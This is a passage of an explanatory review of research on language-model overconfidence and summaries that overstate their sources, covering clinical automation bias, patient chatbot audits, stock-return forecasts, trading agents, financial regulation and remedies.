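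Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, while clinicians keep several possibilities open. This resembles overconfidence, though the researchers didn't measure confidence or test clinicians on the same cases. They also turned off web search and optional reasoning modes, so the models may do better in normal use. Models designed for reasoning still scored higher than the others.

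A doctor who asks a language model for a diagnosis early in a case may get one plausible answer and stop looking. If that answer omits a dangerous condition, the doctor may not order the test that would reveal it.

### Do clinicians follow wrong advice?

Experiments with other kinds of computer advice suggest that clinicians often accept a model's mistakes. This tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it is called automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which established trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

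| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right after a wrong suggestion. The system was fictional and made more mistakes than a hospital would probably accept, so these figures don't predict error rates in practice. According to the review, a language model's fluent, confident style could make the bias worse, but the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

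*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than when they worked alone, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. The tenfold figure is presumably an odds ratio, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a recent model, ChatGPT-5.1. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult the model's recommendations, half of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on assessments by three other models. That group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence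 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Both groups saw the errors, so the trial doesn't measure how much harm the errors did. It suggests that physicians make better use of advice when they have some indication of which recommendations to doubt. The researchers introduced the benchmark figure and the ratings at the same time, so we can't tell which of them helped.

### Evidence that models help clinicians

Models can also improve clinicians' decisions. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with access to a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

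Practising doctors gained much less in an earlier trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with their usual resources, either with or without access to a model. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports, the median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access would probably have done better by following the model more closely, at least on these cases.

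Novices may gain the most from a good answer because they have the least knowledge of their own. Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest that this lack of knowledge also makes them the most vulnerable to a bad answer.

The largest of these trials involved real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a model built into the patient record system. Clinical officers are mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma. The model automatically checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes, and they could ignore its advice. The officers treated 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025.

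Treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the model (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, which means no effect. The researchers estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more for every 1,000 patients.

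The model improved the quality of care documented in records. Experts reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the model. Spending on antibiotics was also slightly lower. However, officers without the model identified more patients at risk of type 2 diabetes.

There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the model. This is reassuring but can't rule out rare injuries. Agweyu and colleagues say a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events this rare.

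The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. In 716 cases, the experts considered the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

At least 634 of those 716 cases involved good advice, even if every neutral or unsafe warning was among them. Clinicians in this trial seem to have ignored sound warnings far more often than they followed bad ones, so measures that make clinicians more sceptical of every answer could do harm as well as good.

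### Patients who ask a chatbot

Patients are less able than clinicians to recognise a bad answer, and many already ask chatbots for advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite surveys finding that one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Each person read one or two of ten medical scenarios, listed conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

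| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People without an assigned chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of correctly naming a condition compared with people who were assigned one, and the two did about equally well at choosing an action. All groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

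Much of the difference between the models' performance alone and with users came from the conversations. In a sample of 30 users, 16 left important information out of their first message. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and users had little to help them pick the right ones.

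Small changes in users' wording could also change a model's advice. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. One response recommended emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues found only a hint that confidence influenced people. When explaining their choices, two users seemed to treat the model like a person, and one remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The study didn't vary or measure confidence, so it can't show how many people relied on a wrong answer because of its tone. The participants also weren't ill, and a person with real symptoms might describe them more fully or be too frightened to judge the answer well. The three models are now old.

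*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a systematic review (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), is more favourable to models. Across the studies it covers, models chose the right level of care in 57.8 to 76.0% of cases, compared with 47.3 to 62.4% for laypeople. Patients may not benefit from that advantage, because Bean and colleagues' trial shows that a model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well people do when they use it.

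### What do chatbots tell patients?

Half of the chatbot answers in a *BMJ Open* audit were problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. In February 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They called an answer problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or come to harm. They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic.

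The researchers wrote questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and acknowledge that this may have overstated how common bad answers are, so the result is not an error rate for everyday questions. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers, which is a reason not to rely on multiple-choice results. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

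The answers were consistently confident and contained few caveats. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions. A patient would therefore have had little warning that an answer was bad, although the researchers didn't ask the chatbots for confidence figures or compare the tone of good and bad answers.

Other audits suggest lower rates for questions that aren't designed to mislead. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four older chatbots answered patients' requests for advice. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% (Claude) to 43.2% (Llama), and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% (Claude) to 13% (GPT-4o and Llama).

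*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested newer chatbots on a type of wrist injury. Eight of 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none, and no answer met the researchers' criterion for potential harm. The audits used different questions and definitions, so comparing them doesn't show how much chatbots have improved.

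Patients may be reassured by the sources a model cites, but these can also be misleading. In the rosacea study, the share of invented references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

Chatbots may link to real sources that have a commercial interest. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes research in which six chatbots answered questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" Of the 5,025 links they provided in response to 540 queries, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments. The share was 53% for Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok.

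The researchers counted sources but did not assess whether the answers were accurate or overconfident. A chatbot can cite a clinic's website and still describe the evidence fairly. However, many of these businesses made unsupported claims about Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy. If a chatbot repeated such a claim, comparing its summary with the source would reveal no overgeneralisation, but the claim would still mislead the patient.

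Chatbots may also struggle to convey the doubt in a patient's own records. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested models on patients' questions about their scan reports. All of them explained medical terms almost perfectly. On questions about diagnostic confidence, however, 31.5% of GPT-4o mini's answers were ambiguous or incomplete and 6.2% were wrong or clinically misleading, while 92.0% of Grok's were fully accurate. Choosing the right model could therefore prevent many of these errors.

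### Human oversight

Boie and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. They suggest that a low confidence score could alert a clinician to review an answer, if the scores are well calibrated. But *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) concludes that even well-calibrated confidence may not be useful, and warns against treating results on exam-style questions as evidence of clinical safety.

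The heart-tracing study shows how such a system could fail. Gemini's median confidence was 95% for both right and wrong readings. If a hospital reviewed only readings below 95%, at least half of the wrong ones would go unreviewed. A threshold above 95% would catch more of them but save little time, because at least half of the correct readings would also go to a doctor.

Having a clinician review every answer avoids that problem but relies on the clinician's judgement. Radiologists accepted wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment, while Kenyan clinical officers often disregarded good ones. Requiring a human to make the final decision therefore doesn't ensure a better decision than the model or the clinician would have made alone.

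## What are the risks in finance?

Investors and analysts use language models to summarise company reports, forecast share prices and sometimes place trades. Most financial studies of these models test their forecasts or their answers to questions about company documents. Few test whether models broaden research findings, so we can only infer that a model would do this with an economics paper, as LLaMA 3.3 did with medical abstracts. The inference is plausible because companies and economists, like medical researchers, qualify their results, and a short summary has little room for the qualifications.

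### Do summaries of company reports lose their qualifiers?

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested this directly on documents from large US companies. They used 300 management discussions (the part of a quarterly report where managers explain the results) and 297 transcripts of earnings calls (where managers discuss the results with analysts). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini shortened the documents to an average of 4–5% of their original length.

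The researchers split the documents and summaries into single facts and labelled each one as a headline result, context or boilerplate. Context includes caveats, comparisons and offsetting news. For example, if a company reported that sales rose by 12%, mostly because it had bought a competitor, the rise would be the headline result and the purchase would be context. Context made up 25% of the facts in the management discussions but only 9% in their summaries. Earnings calls are shorter documents, and their summaries kept more of the context.

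To find out whether the changes mattered, Lee and colleagues had two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, read either the full text or the summary and give a "bearish", "neutral" or "bullish" verdict. They then calculated how often the verdict changed:

flip rate = (documents whose verdict changed) / (all documents).

| What the models read after the full text | Management discussions | Earnings calls |
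|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |

Verdicts vary a little even when a model rereads the same text, but they changed about four times as often when it read a summary instead. For management discussions whose verdict had changed, adding the missing context back to the summary restored the original verdict in 37% of cases, compared with 16 to 19% for adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. Missing context therefore explains some of the changes, but other differences between the summary and the source must explain many of the rest.

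Some models' summaries made verdicts more bearish, while others made them more bullish. An investor who reads summaries from only one model could therefore become more bearish or more bullish about many companies without noticing.

A changed verdict isn't necessarily worse, because the flip rate measures changes from the verdict on the full text, which may itself be wrong. The readers were also small models, and a human analyst who follows a company might remember a caveat missing from the summary. Still, the experiment covers omissions that Peters and Chin-Yee's method can miss. For example, the summary "sales rose by 12%" keeps the past tense and gives no advice, but omits the reason for the rise.

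*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes an automatic check for such faults. GPT-4.1 compares a summary of a financial text with its source and looks for ten kinds of error, including over-generalisation, omitted qualifiers, wrong numbers and invented causes. The summary fails if either of two separate judgements identifies an error. A total failure rate would combine overly broad claims with wrong figures, so only separate counts for each kind of error could be compared with the medical results.

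### The Australian regulator's trial

In early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, compared a model's summaries with people's. Amazon Web Services ran the trial between 15 January and 16 February, according to ASIC's description on interest.co.nz. The model was Llama 2 70B, the older of the two Meta models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study.

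The model summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* reports that the model was instructed to focus on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, and to give page references and context. According to Futurism, the model's summaries scored 47% in blind assessments, while the human ones scored 81%.

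iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* reports that the model did best on coherence and consistency, scoring 10 out of 15 against 12 for people, but scored only 5 for identifying recommendations on regulating conflicts of interest. One assessor complained that the model "made strange choices about what to highlight". Riotact (2024) quotes the trial's report, which describes the model's "limited ability to pick up the nuance or context" as one of its most significant problems. The assessors generally agreed that its summaries could create more work, because staff would have to check the facts and the original sometimes presented the information better.

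Missing nuance resembles the loss of context that Lee and colleagues measured, but the scores don't measure how often the model's claims were broader than their source. Five submissions are also a very small sample. Amazon noted that other promising models came out during the trial and might perform differently, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*. Llama 2 is now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

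### Forecasts of share prices

Forecasts are easier to check than summaries because they can be compared with what later happened in the market. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, December 2025) reports tests of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o was given the weekly returns (percentage gains or losses) of ten unnamed stocks over 12 weeks and asked to rank the stocks by their return in the next week. The stocks came from 1,283 contests on Forcerank, a former website where people had made the same forecasts.

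GPT-4o tended to rank stocks that had just risen near the top. Its rankings gave the latest week more than ten times as much weight as the week before, compared with about three times as much in people's rankings. These stocks tended to reverse their recent moves, so both sets of rankings were negatively related to the returns that followed. GPT-4o's average confidence in its rankings was 73%, but adjusting the forecasts for confidence didn't make them more accurate.

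This habit of extending recent trends, called extrapolation, was similar when the researchers relabelled the same numbers as changes in companies' cash flow instead of share prices. It also appeared in forecasts of the whole US market by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1-preview. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) corrected the same bias by training models further on rational forecasts, so language models can avoid it.

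Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o's calibration by giving it up to ten years of monthly returns for each of 500 randomly chosen stock-month pairs. They asked for the next month's expected return, a low figure with a 10% chance of a worse result, and a high figure with a 10% chance of a better one. The low and high figures form an 80% interval. GPT-4o gave 485 usable replies.

| | GPT-4o's forecast | Stock's past returns | Actual return |
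|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 2.0% | 1.38% | 1.12% |
| Average width of the 80% interval | 21.1 points | 24.8 points | – |
| Actual returns inside the interval | 69.3% | 78.0% | – |

An investor could therefore have got better intervals from the stock's own 10th and 90th percentiles than from the model. Returns were above GPT-4o's high figure 19.3% of the time and below its low figure 11.4% of the time. GPT-4o was too optimistic about the average month but underestimated the chance of a very good one.

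The optimism depended on how the researchers presented the data. GPT-4o's forecasts were 1.76 percentage points higher with a bar chart of returns than with a line chart of prices. With the price chart, they were below the stocks' historical average. When the researchers asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, the mean answer was 4.11%, which compounds to about 62% a year.

Many people may act on such forecasts. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a Markus' Academy summary of a January 2026 talk by Green, reports that 57% of investors use AI to research stocks and about a third use it for final decisions to buy or sell. These figures draw partly on surveys by the investment company Motley Fool. Chen and colleagues describe the company's 2024 survey as covering people who already used generative AI, so the share among all investors may be lower.

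### Why did the verdict on GPT-4o change?

Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) judged GPT-4o more favourably in an earlier version of the same paper, concluding that models were "better at gauging risks than humans". In that version, GPT-4o's 80% intervals contained the actual return 76.9% of the time, compared with 79.0% for intervals based on past returns.

| | September 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
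| Forecasts requested | 10,000 | 500 |
| Coverage of GPT-4o's intervals | 76.9% | 69.3% |
| Coverage of intervals from past returns | 79.0% | 78.0% |
| Average forecast | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The researchers cut the number of forecasts so that they could run more checks of other kinds. With 485 independent forecasts, chance would usually move the coverage by no more than about 4 points, so the smaller sample probably doesn't explain the 7.6-point fall. An unusual choice of months doesn't explain it well either, because the intervals based on past returns did almost as well as before.

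Part of the explanation is GPT-4o's low figures, which were significantly below the stocks' 10th percentiles in 2024 but close to them in 2025. The lower figures in 2024 made the intervals wider. OpenAI may have changed the model between the tests, but this is a guess.

The comparison with people changed less between versions than the headline conclusion did. Both versions compare GPT-4o with a survey of chief financial officers, whose 80% intervals for the market's return contained the actual return only 36% of the time, and GPT-4o did far better in both. But GPT-4o had ten years of returns in its prompt, while the officers were answering a survey about the whole market. Chen and colleagues cite other research in which people also did better when they could see past returns, so part of GPT-4o's advantage may come from having that data.

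GPT-4o also widened its intervals when the researchers asked for more certainty, unlike the models that Epstein and colleagues tested on rough estimates. A list of past returns may make the right width easier to work out.

### From a narrow interval to a large position

Suppose an investor will accept a one-in-ten chance of losing more than $1,000 in a month. A model gives an 80% interval of −10% to +10% for a stock's return. The investor takes −10% as the one-in-ten bad result and works out how much to buy:

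position = acceptable loss / one-in-ten fall = $1,000 / 0.10 = $10,000.

Now suppose that the model's 80% intervals contain the result only 69.3% of the time, and that returns follow a bell curve centred on the interval. On a bell curve, 69.3% of results lie within 1.02 standard deviations of the centre and 80% lie within 1.28. A correct 80% interval would therefore be about 1.25 times as wide, from −12.5% to +12.5%, and the investor should have bought only

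$1,000 / 0.125 = $8,000.

The position is 25% too large. The chance of losing more than $1,000 is about 15%, half as high again as the investor intended.

GPT-4o's actual errors were lopsided, so they would have affected buyers and short sellers differently. Someone who bought shares by this rule would have exceeded the loss limit 11.4% of the time, close to the intended 10%. A short seller, who sells borrowed shares and profits if the price falls, would have exceeded it 19.3% of the time.

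For a buyer, the optimistic average is the bigger danger. The Kelly criterion, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, gives roughly

share of wealth to invest = expected return / (standard deviation)².

Compared with the stocks' past returns, GPT-4o's average forecast was 1.45 times as high (2.0/1.38), and its intervals were narrower by a factor of 1.18 (24.8/21.1). Under the rule, these two moderate errors combine into a large one of 1.45 × 1.18² ≈ 2.0, so an investor would buy about twice as much on GPT-4o's forecast as on the historical figures. This is a rough calculation from averages, and cautious investors stake much less than the rule allows.

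### Executives who consulted ChatGPT

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment that shows how a chatbot can affect people's own forecasts. About 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone, and asked for a second forecast.

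In *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, Çelebi (2025) reports that the executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by $2.20. After a month, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts had proved less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion group's had proved more accurate.

The experiment assigned people at random, so it gives good evidence that ChatGPT and peer discussion moved forecasts in different directions. Its evidence on accuracy is much weaker, because everyone forecast Nvidia's stock over a one-month horizon and the result depended heavily on how the price happened to move. If the price had risen faster, the higher forecasts could have been more accurate. Solving this problem would require testing more stocks and months rather than more executives.

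The study also measured overconfidence indirectly, by counting forecasts with decimals. These became more common after executives used ChatGPT and less common after discussion. A forecast of $131.40 looks more precise than one of $130, but an executive might have copied the figure from ChatGPT's answer. Nobody gave an interval or a probability that could be compared with the result.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT encouraged people to extend Nvidia's past rise, which fits Chen and colleagues' findings on extrapolation. They also suggest that its detailed, confident answers impressed the executives, and that people in groups moderated extreme views to avoid looking naive. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The executives' version of ChatGPT had no live market data, so a version that can search the news might have a different effect.

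### ChatGPT and DeepSeek on Chinese companies

A forecast can also be wrong because the model lacks information about a company, and the user may see no sign of this. *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Each model forecast a company's share price and earnings per share for 31 December 2024, about six months after its training data ended.

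The American model was more optimistic than DeepSeek. Its price forecasts were 2.4 yuan higher on average, or 12.5% of the average share price, and it described the companies more positively. It was also less accurate, with average errors 12.3% larger for share prices and 67.8% larger for earnings. All the price forecasts had the same target date, so a stronger Chinese market on that day would have favoured the more optimistic model.

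Several tests suggest that missing news is the main cause. The gap was larger for companies whose bad news had appeared mainly in Chinese media and smaller for companies that were also listed in the United States. It disappeared when Cao and colleagues added summaries of two years of Chinese news to the prompt. The models also gave similar forecasts for American companies and for invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, so the American model doesn't seem to favour Chinese companies in general.

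Missing news can make a forecast too high or too low. When a company's good news had appeared mainly in Chinese media, GPT-4.1 was the more pessimistic model. An investor therefore can't correct the bias by taking 12.5% off every forecast.

This is a different fault from overconfidence. A model with little information about a company could give a poor forecast with a suitably wide interval around it. It would be overconfident only if the interval were as narrow as for a company it had plenty of information about. The study doesn't show whether that happens, because the researchers didn't ask the models how sure they were.

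Cao and colleagues also found that American analysts became slightly more optimistic about Chinese companies, relative to analysts in China, after ChatGPT's release. The change was concentrated in companies with the largest gaps in news coverage. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove that analysts took their optimism from a chatbot.

### Wrong answers about company documents

Questions about company documents usually have a definite answer, but a model can still take a figure from the wrong year, read thousands as millions or quote a result that the company later corrected. Researchers could measure overconfidence using test collections such as FinQA and TAT-QA, which contain financial questions with known answers.

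Few researchers have done this kind of work. Zhao, Sun and Xu (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models*, searched for studies that tested a measure of uncertainty or reliability on financial data, and found 24 that met their criteria. They sorted these by task, counting two of them under more than one:

| Task | Studies |
|---|---|
| Finding and answering from documents | 11 |
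| Forecasting and risk | 7 |
| Trading and other decisions | 5 |
| Accounting and compliance | 2 |
| Analysis and advice | 1 |

Nine of the 11 studies on documents checked whether evidence supported the model's claims. This can catch a wrong answer but doesn't show how confident the model was in it. Only one study covered advice, which private investors are likely to want from a chatbot. Most of the evidence that models give wrong answers with high confidence therefore comes from general knowledge and medicine.

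Language models make errors about time, which matter particularly in finance. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which a model named COVID-19 as a risk when reading company calls from 2019. Other studies in the review found that models acted as if they had economic data not yet published, and that the knowledge of some 2026 models ended three to six months before the date their developers gave.

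These errors can also make a model look like a better forecaster than it is. Researchers often test a trading strategy on past prices, but the model's training data may include what happened next. In one study that Ren and colleagues cite, trading systems built on language models had Sharpe ratios (returns relative to risk) that were 51 to 62% lower when the test period came after the training data ended. An investor who trusted the earlier results would expect too much from the system, even if the model never stated any confidence.

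### Trading agents that set the size of their bets

A trading agent uses a model to read market information and decide what to buy or sell, sometimes with real money. According to Ren and colleagues, an agent's stated confidence often determines how much it buys. Overconfidence can therefore cause a loss even if no person reads the confidence figure.

Ghosh and Devarakonda (2026), in *FinBench*, give the example of an agent that is right 55% of the time but states 99% confidence. For a bet that doubles the stake or loses it, the Kelly criterion for an agent with stated probability p is

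share of money to stake = 2p − 1.

If f is the share staked and the agent is really right 55% of the time, its money grows at a typical rate per bet of

growth = (1 + f)^0.55 × (1 − f)^0.45 − 1.

| Stated confidence | Share staked | Typical growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | +0.5% |
| 60% | 20% | About 0 |
| 65% | 30% | −1.6% |
| 99% | 98% | −75% |

In every row, the agent wins more often than it loses, but at 10 points of overconfidence it still loses money in the long run. An error of that size is not extreme, since the models that Nel tested on questions from the Kalshi exchange were overconfident by between 4.5 and 16 points. A firm can cap the size of each trade, which would limit the losses whatever confidence the agent stated.

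FinBench is meant to test whether agents have this problem. Using only information available at the time, a model gives an 80% interval and the probability that a stock will rise by the end of the trading day. So far, Ghosh and Devarakonda have reported a pilot with 33 forecasts for three stocks on one day in January 2025, which they say is too small to support conclusions about which models are better.

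Even the pilot's coverage figures are hard to interpret. The pilot reports that, in a group of three forecasts, 83% of GPT-4o's intervals contained the result. With three forecasts, that share can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so the figure must measure something else or contain a mistake.

In Alpha Arena, a live public contest that Ren and colleagues describe, six leading models acted as agents and traded cryptocurrency contracts with real money. For each trade, the model chose how much to trade and how much to borrow, explained its choice and stated its confidence. Most of the models lost money over the short season, and the models' stated confidence did not predict how well they did.

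Overconfidence may not have caused those losses, because poor forecasts, borrowing and trading costs can also lose money. To isolate its effect, a researcher could run the same trades twice, first sizing positions by the agent's stated confidence and then by confidence corrected against past results. Ren and colleagues report that nobody has yet tested whether poor calibration loses money through its effect on position sizes.

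Longer tests suggest that the forecasts themselves are often weak. Ren and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 stocks over 20 years, in which language models lost most of the advantage that earlier research had found. The models' strategies took too little risk when markets rose and too much when they fell.

### What have regulators said?

US bank regulators have left language models out of their newest guidance on financial models. For more than a decade, in guidance known as SR 11-7, regulators told banks to have staff who were independent of a model's developers check it, partly by comparing its predictions with what happened. A bank would also discover through this comparison that a model was overconfident. In April 2026, according to Ren and colleagues, the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 and a matching bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaced SR 11-7. Both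 exclude generative AI and AI agents, which they describe as new and rapidly changing.

Banks and brokers still have other duties. US rules require brokers to keep records that let a regulator reconstruct who ordered what and when. In the European Union, investment firms must test trading algorithms before using them and monitor them in real time. The European Securities and Markets Authority holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they obtain from other companies. It also applies its expectations about governance and explanation to AI.

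If an agent buys 3,000 shares because it stated 90% confidence in a forecast, the order record shows the purchase but not the reason. To find out whether overconfidence caused a loss, an investigator would also need the agent's inputs, its stated confidence and how often its earlier forecasts with the same confidence were correct. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

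Rules for banks and investment firms also do little to protect someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a stock and then buys it themselves. The broker's records will show the purchase but not the forecast that led to it.

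## What reduces the problem?

Summaries that go beyond their source and models with inaccurate confidence need separate remedies, because fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. For example, a model whose confidence is accurate can still leave a dose out of a summary. Researchers have found ways to reduce both problems, but many of these methods require a developer or programmer, and some have side effects, such as needless hedging.

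### Keeping summaries within their source

| Remedy | Evidence so far | Can someone using a chat product apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 0 | Fewer broad claims in one study | Rarely |
| Past-tense instruction | Untested | Yes |
| A different model | Large differences, but the ranking may change with the task | Yes |
| Full sources and an instruction to match claims to evidence | Overclaiming more than halved in one study | Yes |
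| Checking each claim against the source | Better reports in one study | Yes, by hand |
| Tests of generalisation during development | Measures exist, but their effect on models is untested | No |

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0 when the stakes are high, because broad claims were rarer at that setting. Most chat products hide the temperature, but some online services let users change it without programming.

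Peters and Chin-Yee also propose an instruction to report results in the past tense. A developer could add it to every request for a summary without the user seeing it, which is called shadow prompting, or users could type it themselves. They didn't test the instruction. It should stop a model from changing "was effective" to "is effective", but it wouldn't restore a dose or comparator that the summary left out, and lay readers interpret past-tense findings almost as broadly as generics. It would also improve a model's score on their measure, which depended mostly on tense, even if the summaries still left out important limits.

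Repeating part of the source in the prompt has a similar weakness. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, had six open models summarise eight abstracts on yeast biotechnology. Repeating one or two sentences of the abstract brought the summaries' wording closer to the original, even when the researchers chose the sentences at random. But a summary can share most of its words with an abstract and still omit the phrase that limits the finding.

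Peters and Chin-Yee advised using Claude or an older model, but that advice may not suit current models or other tasks. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, 2026) tested seven systems that search for sources and write reports with citations. On one set of research questions, 29% of the main conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna were materially stronger than the cited sources supported. The figure was 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Combining many sources is a different task from summarising one abstract, so these results don't show which model is best for a single paper.

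Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore tested giving the models the full text of the sources, an instruction to match their conclusions to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of main conclusions that materially overclaimed across 61 questions.

| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
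| Web search and the instruction | 26% | 44% |
| Full sources | 23% | 51% |
| Full sources and the instruction | 12% | 25% |

Of these, giving a model the full sources is most like pasting a paper into a chatbot. With the full sources, the instruction roughly halved overclaiming, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee's instruction to avoid inaccuracies usually increased it. A request about the strength of the evidence may work better than a general request for accuracy, but neither study compared the two on the same texts.

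A language model scored these conclusions. In a sample, a human annotator agreed with only 62% of its judgments that a conclusion materially overclaimed, so the true rates may be lower. Because the same model scored every version, the fall in overclaiming is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Giving a model extra text to work from doesn't always help. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on summaries of 200 clinical trials, where the main fault was unsupported claims. When related information from a database of medical research was added, an automatic score for how well the source supported the summary rose by only about 0.01.

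### Checking claims and testing models

Singha Roy and colleagues' scoring method could also be used to check a report before anyone relies on it. It picks out the main conclusions, collects source passages that support each one, and separately searches for passages that limit or contradict it. A model then identifies the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the sources, from adding a caveat to replacing the conclusion.

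The researchers gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the collected passages and asked them to revise their reports. On an expert-written marking scheme, Luna's score rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 12.0. Revising without the passages raised the scores by only 0.4 and 1.1 points. The marking scheme covers overall quality, and the revised reports were two to three times as long, so part of the gain may come from added content.

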